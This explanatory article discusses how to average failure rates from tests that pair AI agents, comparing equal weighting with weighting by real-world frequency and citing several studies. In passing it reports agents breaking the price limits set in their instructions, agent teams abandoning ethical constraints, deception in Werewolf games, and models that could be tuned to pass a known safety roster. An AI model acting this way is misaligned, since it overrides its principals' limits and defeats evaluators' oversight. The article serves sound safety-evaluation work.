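# Averaging Multi-Agent Risk Scores: Equal Weight for Every Agent Pairing or Weight by Real-World Frequency

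## From a table of agent pairings to a single risk score

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to work through a task over many steps, such as booking travel, writing code or negotiating a price. As companies put these agents to work, the agents increasingly deal with one another, and researchers have begun to test them in combination. A common test places two models in the same task, repeats the task many times and counts how often something goes wrong. Testing every pairing in a set of models produces a table of failure rates. Anyone who wants a single risk score has to decide how much weight to give each pairing, and there are several defensible ways to do so.

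### Testing agents together

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) described the AI systems of the day as "developed and tested in isolation", although such systems would soon interact. Two agents can each perform well alone and still choose incompatible strategies, just as driving on the left and driving on the right are both safe until drivers who follow different rules share a road. To test a similar case, the researchers tuned one GPT-3.5 model to American conventions, under which a car pulls over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another to Indian conventions, under which it pulls over to the left. Untuned models failed in 2 of 40 simulations, while the two specialised models failed in 31 of 40 (77.5 per cent). The researchers deliberately picked conventions that clash, so this rate doesn't estimate how often agents fail in practice, but it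 does show that a failure can come from the combination of two agents rather than from either one alone.

Copies of a single model can fail together too. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares a lone agent with a team of agents running on the same model across 12 consultancy and software tasks. In the consultancy tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 working alone scored 2.92 points higher than the team on a seven-point scale of adherence to its developer's published principles. Excluding cases in which the model refused the job, the gap was still 2.27 points. Team members worked on narrow sub-problems and dropped the ethical constraints that applied to the whole task.

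In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) expect agents from different companies to interact more and more, with the possibility of failures that no single organisation's controls cover. A firm whose agents interact this way often cannot choose which model the other company uses, so it has reason to want test results for many possible partners.

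### Running a pairing test

To run a pairing test, an evaluator chooses a set of models (the roster), a task for two agents, and a rule for what counts as a failure. A pairing is any two agents in the same interaction, including an agent and its own copy. Each pairing performs the task repeatedly, and a grader marks each outcome, until there are enough runs to estimate r_ij, the share of runs that end in harm or failure when model i interacts with model j. The pairing table has one cell for each pairing.

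Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, ran a test of this kind on five older models: GPT-4.1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Each model bargained as buyer and as seller against every model, including itself, making 25 pairings. Every pairing negotiated over the same 600 product listings (15,000 negotiations in total), so differences between pairings reflect the models rather than the goods. In 200 of the listings, the seller's minimum price was above the buyer's maximum, so any deal meant that at least one agent had broken the price limit in its instructions. The share of these listings that ended in a deal is therefore a clear failure rate for each pairing.

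A smaller table with invented figures is easier to work with. Suppose an evaluator has three models, A, B and C, agree on delivery dates in pairs, with each agent acting for a different firm. One agent opens the conversation and the other replies. A run counts as a failure if either agent reveals its client's confidential information. Each pairing runs 100 times, and the cells show the failure rate in per cent.

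| | A replies | B replies | C replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A opens** | 2 | 6 | 20 |
| **B opens** | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| **C opens** | 16 | 6 | 15 |

Model A looks safe when paired with its own copy, but its pairing with Model C has the highest failure rate in the table, at 20 per cent. That is higher than either model's rate with itself, so testing each model only against its own copy would have missed the risk. The figures are also imprecise, since two failures in 100 runs are compatible with a true rate between about 0.2 and 7 per cent.

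### Choices inside the table

Before anyone averages the cells, the evaluator has already made decisions that affect the answer. One concerns order. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, had two models solve a maze together. Each model saw a copy of the map with about half the squares hidden, and the two had to agree on every move. The score is the fraction of the shortest route that the pair had covered by its last valid position, so 1 means that the pair reached the goal. It measures progress, not harm, and a high figure is good. For three OpenAI models, all of them old by now, the results fill a complete grid:

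| | o3 second | gpt-4.1 second | gpt-4.1-mini second |
|---|---|---|---|
| **o3 first** | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| **gpt-4.1 first** | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| **gpt-4.1-mini first** | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.39 |

The small model gpt-4.1-mini and the stronger o3 together scored 0.77 when o3 began and 0.62 when gpt-4.1-mini did, a difference well outside the margins of error. The transcripts suggest that the opening messages caused the gap. When o3 began, it set out a coordinate system and asked for the missing squares. When gpt-4.1-mini began with a vaguer message, o3 partly copied that style and planned only a few steps ahead. Order made no difference between o3 and gpt-4.1, which scored 0.76 both ways. It also made very little difference in a supply-chain bargaining experiment, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), where agents reached agreement in 98.4 per cent of cases when the buyer opened and 99.4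 per cent when the seller did. Whether order matters therefore has to be tested for each task.

Roles make the two agents differ more than order does, because they give them different aims. Bergemann and colleagues found that, in listings where no good deal existed, GPT-4.1 broke its own price limit in 2.3 per cent of negotiations as a seller and 0.2 per cent as a buyer. Evaluators usually address this by running both arrangements. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), a study of consumer bargaining, has each of nine models play both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. An evaluator who then merges the two arrangements into one cell has already taken an average. Reporting 0.70 for o3 and gpt-4.1-mini assumes that each opens half of their conversations.

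The diagonal of the table holds self-pairings, in which a model is paired with its own copy. Evaluators differ on whether to include them, and the decision can matter a good deal. In the party game Werewolf, a secret minority of players tries to outlast the rest by deceiving them. *SocialGym* (2026) reports that GPT-5-mini won 89 per cent of its games as the werewolves against other models, but 37 per cent when its own copies filled both sides. If a werewolf win stands for successful deception, a table without the diagonal makes this model look much more dangerous than a table of self-pairings alone. In the maze study, claude-sonnet-4 scored lower with itself (0.48) than with three models from other companies (between 0.54 and 0.90). That low score is partly an artefact of the automatic grading, which could not follow copies of the model when they split up to explore separately, as they sometimes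 did.

Groups of more than two agents do not fit a two-way grid without some further convention. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, fill six seats from two models and vary the split from one seat to five, so each pair of models gets several cells. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) tests teams of one Grok 3 Mini agent and one to four copies of o4-mini in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. The mixed teams' scores fell between those of teams made up of only one of the models, but the design leaves out teams in which the stronger model is the majority. *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogame* (2026), a tournament of board games, does not use pairs. Its main comparison puts 12 participants into three-player matches, 48 for each game, and balances the seats so that everyone appears equally often. Twelve participants can form 220 different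 trios, so most trios never meet in a given game, and each participant's score depends partly on the schedule.

Two-player tables have gaps too, because the number of cells grows with the square of the number of models and full tables become expensive to run. Davidson and colleagues tested 32 models alone and with their own copies, but a full grid for 32 models has 1,024 cells. At their minimum of 50 runs for each mixed pairing, the 992 cells that pair different models would have taken almost 50,000 conversations of up to 50 turns each, so they ran selected combinations instead. Averaging over a table with gaps gives no weight to untested pairings or to models the evaluator left out, as if they never occurred.

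### The weighted average

Once the cells are in place, almost every method of averaging them is a version of one formula:

R = Σ w_ij × r_ij, with Σ w_ij = 1

Here R is the single risk score, r_ij is the failure rate in a cell, and w_ij is the weight of that cell. The sums run over all cells of the table. The weights are never negative and sum to one, so R always lies between the lowest and highest rates in the table. If every cell had the same rate, the weights would not matter. The more the rates differ, the further apart two evaluators' scores can be when they weight the same data differently.

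The uniform average, which counts every tested pairing equally, is one choice of weights among many. If self-pairings are included and the two orders of each pair are counted separately, n models give n² cells, and each weight w_ij is 1/n². For models A, B and C, each cell has a weight of one ninth, and the score is 81/9, or 9.0 per cent. Without the self-pairings, each of the six remaining cells has a weight of one sixth, and the score rises to 10.0 per cent. If the self-pairings are kept but the two orders of each pair are first averaged into one value, there are six pairings, three of them self-pairings, and their mean is 8.5 per cent. An evaluator could report any of these figures as "the average over pairings", so the score means little unless the evaluator also states what counted as a pairing.

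Other weights move the score further, even though the cell values stay the same. If A with its own copy gets half the weight and the other eight cells share the rest equally, R falls to 5.9 per cent. If A with its own copy gets half and the two orders of A with C split the other half equally, R is 10.0 per cent.

Real tables can be as uneven as the invented one. GPT-4.1's failure rate of 2.3 per cent as a seller is a uniform average over five buyers. Against o3, it broke its price limit in 11.5 per cent of the negotiations where no good deal existed. One fifth of 11.5 is 2.3, so its rate with each of the other four buyers must have been zero. The average would be the right forecast if GPT-4.1 met the five buyers equally often, much too low if it dealt mainly with o3, and too high if it never met o3.

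### What the number is for

When a formula leaves the weights free, which weights to use depends on what the reader wants to learn from the score. People use a pairing table to answer at least three different questions.

An insurer or a regulator may ask how risky a typical real encounter is. To answer this, evaluators weight each pairing's risk score by its encounter rate w_ij, the share of all real interactions that take place between model i and model j. The resulting prevalence-weighted average is the chance that a randomly chosen real encounter goes wrong. Pairing tests don't measure encounter rates, so evaluators who lack this data can try to infer it from each model's share of total usage, but they then have to make an assumption about how agents mix.

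A company choosing a model to deploy needs instead a single score for each model across the partners it might meet. Averaging over the three possible partners and both orders gives 8.3 per cent for A, 5.3 per cent for B and 13.3 per cent for C. Weighting the partners equally is again a choice, and so is whose failures to count. In the negotiations where no good deal existed, o3 as a buyer broke its own limit in 0.1 per cent of cases, while the sellers facing it broke theirs in 5.0 per cent. o3 would be one of the safest buyers if the score counted only a model's own failures, but the riskiest by a wide margin if it also counted the failures a model induces in its partners.

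Someone responsible for a system that must not fail may care only about the worst case. The simplest score for that is the highest cell, which is 20 per cent for A and C in the small table. An average can hide this cell almost completely. Across all 25 pairings in the bargaining test, sellers broke their limits in 55 of the 5,000 negotiations where no good deal existed, or 1.1 per cent, but 50 of those 55 had o3 as the buyer.

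## The case for counting every tested pairing equally

The uniform average has practical advantages over any weighting based on real use, although it can hide a dangerous pairing, as it did in the bargaining test. An evaluator can compute it from the pairing table alone, without sales figures or usage logs. Other people who run the same test on the same models should get nearly the same score. The score also doesn't change when customers switch companies, so if it rises between two tests of the same roster, either the agents' behavior changed or the rise is due to chance.

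### Repeatable scores and new models

Repeatability matters most to evaluators who run the same test for years. Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, describe a system that Google DeepMind and the data science platform Kaggle use to rank language models across ten games. They designed it so that a fixed list of game rules, model versions, prompts and scoring rules is enough to reproduce each set of results. Reproducing scores weighted by usage would also require usage data, which changes constantly and which outsiders often cannot see.

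A model has no users on the day of its release, so weights based on past use would give its pairings no influence when people know least about it. Equal weights count those pairings in full from the start. Plomecka and colleagues schedule each new model against every existing one, in both orders, with the full target number of matches. They also tie the rating scale to the average of a fixed set of older models, so that adding a model doesn't shift everyone's score. A plain average over all pairings does change whenever a model is added, so an evaluator who wants to compare one year with the next must also keep reporting the score for the old roster.

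Equal pairing also makes comparisons between models fair. If one model mostly played weak opponents and another mostly played strong ones, their records would be weak evidence of which was better. *SocialGym* avoids this with a round-robin tournament. In its two-player games, each of ten models plays every other model six times. *SocialGym* uses the results to compute chess-style ratings rather than a plain average, but a model's score depends on its opponents under either method, so the reason for a balanced schedule applies to both.

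To play fewer matches than a full round robin requires, Plomecka and colleagues start with the same target number of matches for every ordered pair of models, then lower a pair's target once they are more than 95 per cent confident which model is stronger. This saved 61.9 per cent of the matches in the eight games without teams. The method suits a ranking better than a risk score, because an evaluator can be sure which model is stronger long before they have a precise failure rate for the pairing.

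Pooling uneven numbers of runs can also undo equal weighting by accident. In the small table of models A, B and C, every cell had 100 runs and the uniform average was 9.0 per cent. If the evaluator had run the cell in which A opens and C replies 300 times, and its failure rate had stayed at 20 per cent, pooling all 1,100 runs would have given 11.0 per cent, because the riskiest cell would have counted three times as much as any other. To keep the weights equal, the evaluator must calculate each cell's rate first and then average the nine rates.

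### The argument from ignorance

Some people would argue that equal weights are more than a convenience. If nobody knows how often each pairing occurs, they would say, there is no reason to think that one is more common than another, so all of them should count as equally likely. On this view, the uniform average is the best available estimate of the risk in a typical real encounter.

The economist Keynes (1921), in *A Treatise on Probability*, named the rule behind this argument the principle of indifference. It assigns equal probabilities to alternatives when there is no known reason to favour any of them. Keynes warned that it can lead to contradictions. Suppose we know nothing about the size of any country's population. Under the principle, a man is as likely to live in Great Britain as in France, and as likely to live in Ireland as in France. He is therefore twice as likely to live in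 the British Isles as in France. But if we start with the British Isles and France as the two alternatives, he is equally likely to live in either.

Pairing tables have the same problem. Take a roster with three models from Company X and one from Company Y. In this invented example, two agents fail 2 per cent of the time when both run on X's models, 20 per cent of the time when one runs on X's and the other on Y's, and 4 per cent of the time when both run on Y's. An evaluator who knows nothing about real encounters could spread the weight equally over pairings, over models or over companies:

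| Equal weight for each | X with X | X with Y | Y with Y | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pairing** | 6/10 | 3/10 | 1/10 | 7.6% |
| **Model** | 9/16 | 6/16 | 1/16 | 8.9% |
| **Company** | 1/4 | 2/4 | 1/4 | 11.5% |

In the first row, it doesn't matter which agent opens the conversation, so there are ten pairings, six of them between X's models. In the second row, each of the two agents is equally likely to run on any of the four models. In the third, each agent is equally likely to come from either company. None of the rows uses information about which agents meet, yet the last score is about 50% higher than the first.

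Keynes proposed fixing this by applying the principle only to alternatives that cannot be split into smaller alternatives of the same kind. This gives a reason to prefer the second row to the first, because an encounter between two different models can arise in two ways, depending on which model takes which seat, while a self-pairing can arise in only one. Counting all 16 assignments of models to seats separately gives the same weights as drawing each agent's model at random.

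Even this step needs an assumption about how agents meet. Norton illustrates this with two coins in *Problems for Probability*, a set of course notes on paradoxes. If someone has tossed both fairly, one head and one tail is twice as likely as two heads. But if a collector has put the coins on display, he may well have wanted to show both sides, so one head and one tail could be almost certain. Similarly, the 16 combinations are equally likely only if the model in one seat has no bearing on the model in the other. That condition would not hold at a firm that buys all its agents from one supplier.

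The repair helps less in choosing between models and companies as the unit to count. Keynes was willing to apply the principle to countries as long as no country contained another, and both companies and models meet that standard. Models are not obviously the smallest units either, since the same model can run with different instructions and tools, and an evaluator could treat each version as a separate agent.

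A clear smallest unit doesn't always remove the conflict either. Norton describes a diamond-shaped board of 13 squares, with rows of one, three, five, three and one. Someone has picked a square, and we don't know how. If each of the five rows is equally likely, the single squares at the top and bottom each have a probability of one fifth. Both are in the middle column, so that column has a probability of at least two fifths. But the columns have the same pattern as the rows, and treating the columns as equally likely would give the middle one a probability of only one fifth.

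The claim of complete ignorance is also rarely true. Keynes held that two alternatives cannot be equally probable if there is any ground for discriminating between them. An evaluator usually has some grounds, such as knowing that one model is the default in a popular product while another has almost disappeared from use. Such facts are enough to rule out equal encounter rates, even though they don't supply exact ones.

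Norton keeps a weaker rule, that people with no reason to prefer one possibility should not prefer it, but denies that this always implies equal probabilities. For pairing tests, this rule supports equal weights as an even-handed convention, but it does not make the uniform average an estimate of how often real encounters go wrong.

### How the roster sets the weights

The main objection to the uniform average is that the evaluator still sets the weights by choosing which models to test. If Company X released a fourth model that behaved just like its first three, the score in the first row of the table would fall from 7.6 to 6.9 per cent, even though no agent had become safer.

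*Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) shows how large the effect can be. An agent's score is its "population return", its average result against a bot drawn uniformly at random from a set of 43. Each match has 1,000 throws, and the agent gains a point for every win and loses one for every defeat. The bots come from two programming competitions held in the early 2000s. Programmers entered 25 of them, and the other 18 are "seed bots", most of them very simple. One always plays rock, and another cycles through the three moves in a fixed order.

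Lanctot and colleagues had several sizes of Chinchilla, an older language model, predict each opponent's next move and play the move that beats it. The smallest version appeared to be a winning player, with a population return (its average across all opponents) of 110, but it averaged 315 against the seed bots and −38 against the 25 competition entries. Whether it wins or loses on average therefore depends on whether the roster includes bots that nobody expected to play well. The largest version averaged 201 overall, with 351 against the seed bots and 93 against the entries, and five of the most predictable seed bots supplied more than half of its total points. The researchers combined the average with a measure of how heavily an agent loses to its toughest opponent.

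A fixed roster makes a score repeatable, but the researchers also found that agents score higher when they have trained against the bots on it. An agent that trained against all 43 bots reached a population return of 220. When they trained agents of the same type on 33 bots and tested them on the other ten, the average was only 120 to 130. A developer who knows the roster of a safety test could train a model to behave well with the listed partners, and the model's score would then understate the risk with others.

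### Equal weights in a negotiation test

*The Automated but Risky Game* uses a task closer to real commerce. Nine models bargained as both buyer and seller over 50 products, including cars, electronics and houses. The buyer had one of five budgets, from 20 per cent above the retail price to 20 per cent below the wholesale cost. A full run has 250 negotiations for each of the 81 pairings, or 20,250 in total. The researchers measured how far the final price fell below the retail price and how often an agent broke its limit. They compared models by their averages across partners.

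The choice of seller affected the price much more than the choice of buyer did. With GPT-3.5 as the seller, the average discount differed by only 2.6 percentage points between the best and worst buyers, compared with 14.9 points between the best and worst sellers when GPT-3.5 was the buyer. The seller also mattered more in a separate comparison, in which GPT-3.5 bargained with the stronger DeepSeek-R1. Compared with DeepSeek-R1 bargaining with its own copy, GPT-3.5 accepted prices 14.1 per cent lower as the seller but paid only 2.1 per cent more as the buyer.

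Because of this asymmetry, equal weighting is nearly harmless when averaging GPT-3.5's results as a seller but a serious assumption when averaging its results as a buyer. An average always lies within the range of the values being averaged, so reweighting the buyers could move GPT-3.5's average discount as a seller by at most 2.6 points. Reweighting the sellers could move its average as a buyer by up to 14.9 points.

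GPT-3.5 was the weakest negotiator in the study and already obsolete, yet it counted as much as any other model. It made up one ninth of every model's partners and took part in 17 of the 81 pairings. It also affected the failure rates. GPT-3.5 sold below cost in 5.75 per cent of its negotiations and the small model Qwen2.5-7B in 7.91 per cent, while none of the other seven sellers went above 2.14 per cent. The uniform average is 2.3 per cent across all nine sellers and 1.0 per cent without those two.

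The roster was also skewed towards OpenAI, which made five of the nine models. Two came from DeepSeek and two from the Qwen family. Pairings between two OpenAI models made up 25 of the 81 cells, or 31 per cent. If each agent had been equally likely to come from any of the three developers, these pairings would have had a weight of 11 per cent.

The five budgets also had equal weight, and they mattered just as much. Buyers exceeded their budgets only at the three lower levels, where they could not afford the full retail price. A shop whose customers could all pay the listed price would have seen none of these failures. Qwen2.5-7B sold below cost in almost 18.5 per cent of negotiations at the lowest budget, more than twice its overall rate.

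### A visible choice or an uncertain estimate

Defenders of the uniform average can accept all this and reply that readers can at least see what is arbitrary about it. Anyone can read the list of nine models, notice GPT-3.5 and recalculate the average without it, provided that the evaluator has published the score for each pairing. If the weights came from a company's private usage data or an analyst's guess about which agents interact, readers could not check them and could mistake an error for a fact about the world.

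There is also some evidence that equal weights can be more accurate than estimated ones. Economists often combine several forecasts into one, and *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of this work, reports that the simple average often beats more sophisticated weighting. The usual explanation is that estimating the weights introduces errors. These errors outweigh the benefit when even the best possible weights would improve the forecast only a little. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) cites an analysis by Smith and Wallis of one such case, in which the best weights are close to equal.

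The comparison is limited because forecasters eventually learn what happened and can see which method did better, while evaluators of agent pairings seldom have a real failure rate to check against. The condition about near-equal weights still applies, as the table of models A, B and C shows. Suppose A meeting its own copy accounts for 15 per cent of real encounters and the other eight cells share the rest equally. The true risk is then 8.7 per cent, very close to the uniform average of 9.0. An evaluator whose estimate of A's self-pairing share was wrong by 20 percentage points would be off by 1.6 points. If that share were really 50 per cent, the true risk would be 5.9 per cent. The uniform average would then be 3.1 points too high, while an estimate with the same 20-point error would still be off by only 1.6.

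## The case for weighting pairings by how often they meet

In the last example, each score was judged by how far it was from the true failure rate of real encounters. Anyone who wants to know how much harm to expect in use needs that rate. The prevalence-weighted average weights each pairing by its encounter rate w_ij, so it equals the true failure rate by definition, while an average with any other weights would match it only by coincidence.

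How much luck the uniform average needs is clear from its error. For a table with n² cells:

uniform average − true rate = Σ (1/n² − w_ij) × r_ij

The error is zero if common pairings are, on the whole, as risky as rare ones, but there are reasons to doubt that. Developers gain most from fixing failures in the pairings their customers encounter every day, which would make common pairings safer and the uniform average too high. Fraudsters may steer their agents towards partners that are easy to cheat, which would make risky pairings more common and the uniform average too low.

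### The same argument for single models

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, argue for this kind of weighting in tests of one model at a time. They reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79 per cent rely mainly or entirely on pass rates. A plain pass rate ignores how often users make each kind of harmful request. In an appendix, the researchers therefore multiply each failure rate by the real-world frequency of the request:

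calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries

The refusal rates come from AIR 2024, a benchmark of harmful requests, and the frequencies from WildChat, a collection of about a million real user queries to chatbots. Claude 3 Haiku, a model from 2024, failed to refuse 19.4 per cent of the test requests for sexual content and 15.2 per cent of those involving violence or extremism. These failure rates are similar, but sexual content made up 5.93 per cent of real queries and violence or extremism only 0.79 per cent. Multiplying each failure rate by the matching share of queries gives calibrated frequencies of 1.15 and 0.12 per cent, almost a tenfold difference.

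The paper also says that calibration preserves the ranking of models. This is true within a category, because every model's failure rate is multiplied by the same number, but the ranking can change when the categories are added together. When the four categories in the appendix are weighted equally, Claude 3 Opus refused 85.1 per cent of requests and the small model Llama 3 8B refused 82.9 per cent. Weighting by real frequency reverses their order. Opus would fail to refuse a harmful request in about 2.0 per cent of all queries, compared with 1.4 per cent for Llama, because Opus did worse on sexual content, which accounts for 86 per cent of the real requests in the four categories.

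The percentages are rough because WildChat's users are not a representative sample, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge, and people may word their requests differently from the benchmark. The tenfold gap between the two categories is large enough to remain despite considerable error, but the reversal between Opus and Llama is less certain. For interacting agents, pairings replace harm categories, and encounter rates replace shares of queries.

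### Partners as a distribution

Researchers who train agents by trial and error in simulated worlds had already worked out how to make the mix of partners part of a test. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a company that makes self-driving cars. The company doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or the majority, and the proportion may change from day to day, so it needs cars that drive safely in either case.

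Melting Pot, a set of more than 80 test scenarios, describes each group of agents as a probability distribution over policies, which are rules for choosing actions. For each game, the evaluator draws some players from the group under test and the rest from a background group that the tested agents have never met. The score is the tested players' average reward. They outnumber the background players in "resident" mode and are outnumbered in "visitor" mode. A third mode uses copies of one policy for every player, to see what would happen if everyone acted the same way.

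These modes correspond roughly to different usage shares, meaning the fraction of all agent activity that runs on a given model. A model with a tiny share is nearly always a visitor, while a dominant model mostly meets its own copies. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) added roles, which let the evaluator draw players from a different distribution for each role. This is useful for a market where buyers and sellers tend to run on different models.

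Melting Pot's designers chose its mixes to cover many social situations. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a later contest for language-model agents whose organisers did the same. Twenty-five teams submitted agents for tasks such as haggling and organising a strike, and the organisers tested them as both residents and visitors with partners kept secret from the teams. All the agents ran on Gemma 2, so the contest compared the software that teams had built around the model. Neither project tried to estimate how often agents would meet each kind of partner in use.

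### From usage shares to encounter rates

Usage shares are easier to estimate than encounter rates, so a natural approach is to derive one from the other. The simplest assumption is random mixing, under which agents meet in proportion to their usage shares. If s_i is model i's share, the chance that both agents in an encounter run on model i is s_i × s_i. The chance that the first runs on i and the second on j is s_i × s_j, and the reverse order is equally likely. This gives:

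- self-pairing of model i: s_i²
- mixed pairing of models i and j, in either order: 2 × s_i × s_j

The weights sum to one because their total is (s_1 + s_2 + … + s_n)² and the shares sum to one. With equal shares, every cell of the table gets the same weight, so the uniform average over all n² cells is the right forecast when all the tested models are equally popular and mix at random.

Suppose models A, B and C from the earlier table have usage shares of 60, 30 and 10 per cent. The failure rate below for each mixed pairing is the average of the rates for its two orders.

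| Pairing | Failure rate | Share of encounters | Failures per 100 encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A with A | 2% | 36% | 0.72 |
| B with B | 4% | 9% | 0.36 |
| C with C | 15% | 1% | 0.15 |
| A with B | 5% | 36% | 1.80 |
| A with C | 18% | 12% | 2.16 |
| B with C | 7% | 6% | 0.42 |
| **Total** | | **100%** | **5.61** |

The risk score is 5.6 per cent, below the uniform average of 9.0. If A and C swapped shares, the score would be 10.8 per cent. In the table, Model C has only a tenth of all activity but takes part in 19 per cent of encounters and almost half of all failures.

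### Buyers, sellers and Project Deal

When the two agents have different roles, each model needs a separate usage share for each role. Let b_i be the share of all buying that runs on model i, and v_j the share of all selling that runs on model j. If buyers and sellers meet at random, the encounter rate for buyer i and seller j is b_i × v_j. Suppose every shop uses one model and every shopper another. Each model then has half of all activity, so the simple formula would predict that half of all encounters are self-pairings, when in fact none would be.

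Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) provides real prices for working through the role case. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings, with a budget of $100 each and no human approval of individual deals. Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's leading model at the time. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Employees actually exchanged goods in only one of the four markets, which was all-Opus.

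The four markets produced 782 deals at a mean price of $20.05. For the same item, Opus sellers earned $2.68 more than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. Both differences were statistically significant. Anthropic cautions that the agents chose their own deals, so the figures may overstate the effect if Opus was better at finding good opportunities.

The gap looks larger when comparing average prices: Opus sold to Haiku for $24.18 and to Opus for $18.63. But these deals were not matched by item. With matching, an estimated $2.45 of the $5.55 difference comes from having Haiku rather than Opus as the buyer. The rest may reflect what the agents bought.

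To turn these prices into a risk score, count a deal as mismatched when the two sides run on different models, and treat the money lost by the side with Haiku as the harm. Compared with a deal between two Opus agents, a Haiku buyer facing an Opus seller loses $2.45 and a Haiku seller facing an Opus buyer loses $2.68. The average loss per deal then depends heavily on who uses which model:

| Opus's share of selling | Opus's share of buying | Opus sells to Haiku | Haiku sells to Opus | All mismatched deals | Average loss per deal |
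|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% | $1.28 |
| 90% | 90% | 9% | 9% | 18% | $0.46 |
| 90% | 10% | 81% | 1% | 82% | $2.01 |

The first row corresponds to the two mixed markets. Even odds work well for measuring price effects because they produce plenty of every kind of deal, but they also make about half of all deals mismatched. An average over those markets would therefore depend on Anthropic's design as much as on the models' abilities. If Opus had 90 per cent of both buying and selling, the same price effects would produce an average loss little more than a third as large. In the last row, where sellers mostly use Opus and buyers mostly use Haiku, the loss is higher than in the experiment, although each model still has half of all activity.

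Two models with equal numbers of agents can still have unequal shares of the encounters. In the mixed markets, Opus users completed about two more deals each than Haiku users. The average participant took part in between five and six deals per market, so Opus, with only half of the agents, probably had about 59 per cent of the places in deals. Under random mixing, 35 per cent of deals would then be between two Opus agents and 17 per cent between two Haiku agents, rather than 25 per cent each. The share of mismatched deals would barely change, at 48 per cent rather than 50. Usage shares for this purpose should therefore be based on places in encounters, not on numbers of customers or installed agents.

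### Like-with-like mixing

Random mixing is often a doubtful assumption, because who deployed an agent may affect which agents it meets. Reid and colleagues distinguish between systems in which one organisation governs every agent, shared platforms with agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. A company that runs a team of agents may well use the same model for all of them, while an agent on the open internet has to interact with whatever agents it meets.

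A simple way to allow for this is to let a fraction a of all encounters be between agents on the same model, with the remaining encounters following random mixing. The weights become:

- self-pairing of model i: a × s_i + (1 − a) × s_i²
- mixed pairing of models i and j: (1 − a) × 2 × s_i × s_j

When a is 0, agents mix at random, and when a is 1, they meet only copies of themselves. Increasing a moves weight from mixed pairings to the diagonal of the table without changing any model's overall usage share.

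The risk score changes linearly with a between two easily calculated figures, one for random mixing (a = 0) and one for agents that meet only their own copies (a = 1). For models A, B and C with shares of 60, 30 and 10 per cent, these figures are 5.6 and 3.9 per cent, so the score is about 4.8 per cent when a is 0.5. If the shares of A and C are swapped, the figures are 10.8 and 10.4 per cent, so the evaluator hardly needs to know a. In Project Deal's terms, raising a from 0 to 0.4 at even shares would cut mismatched deals from 50 to 30 per cent.

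A single value of *a* may still be too simple. Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, simulated a social network whose agents could choose which posts to comment on. They used five open-weight models, two or three per run, and compared almost 120,000 comments with what random mixing would predict. Agents running on gpt-oss-20b commented on posts by others on the same model 44 per cent more often than predicted, while agents running on Magistral-Small did so 15 per cent less often than predicted.

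Agents on all five models also favoured posts by gpt-oss-20b, which on average attracted 1.42 times their proportional share of comments. Agents were not told which model had written a post, and the researchers trace the effect mainly to writing style. The preference was stronger when four models shared the network. These figures come from a simulation with small models and are not encounter rates for any real platform, but they show that when agents can choose their partners, some models may attract far more than their proportional share of encounters. A formula with one value of *a* for every model cannot represent this, so an evaluator would need to estimate the encounter rate for each pairing.

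### How bad a failure is, and for whom

Critics can object that frequency is not severity. A pairing that often causes small losses may matter less than one that occasionally causes a disaster. The usual answer is to add a cost to the formula. If c_ij is the average cost of a failure when model i meets model j, then:

expected cost per encounter = Σ w_ij × r_ij × c_ij

Suppose a leak of confidential information costs $100 in every pairing of A, B and C. With shares of 60, 30 and 10 per cent, the expected cost is $5.61 per encounter. Now suppose banks use C for large deals with one another, so that a leak between two C agents costs $5,000. The expected cost rises to $12.96 per encounter, and the pairing of C with itself accounts for 58 per cent of that cost but only 1 per cent of encounters.

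Costs are often harder to estimate than frequencies. Yu and colleagues estimate the cost of copyright claims against a chatbot platform with 1,000 users a day. They combine GPT-4 Turbo's failure rate of 0.6 per cent on adversarial copyright requests with rough estimates of how common such requests are, how often infringement leads to a legal claim and how much courts award. Using an award of $31,591, the midpoint of past awards on a logarithmic scale, they arrive at around $10,000 a year. An unusually high award of about $2.9 million would make the result roughly 90 times larger. Using the midpoint probably also makes the estimate too low, because a few huge awards pull the ordinary average far above it. An evaluator who adds costs should therefore publish the failure rates separately, so that readers can apply their own cost estimates.

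Weighting by frequency can also hide the risk to people who use rare models. In the example with A, B and C, the overall risk of 5.6 per cent mostly reflects the risk to users of A and B. The risk per encounter for users of model i is the average failure rate across its partners, weighted by how often i meets each one. Under random mixing, this is 4.5 per cent for A, 4.9 per cent for B and 14.4 per cent for C. Users of C face more than three times the risk that users of A do, but C has so little weight in the total that an improvement in A could hide a further deterioration in C.

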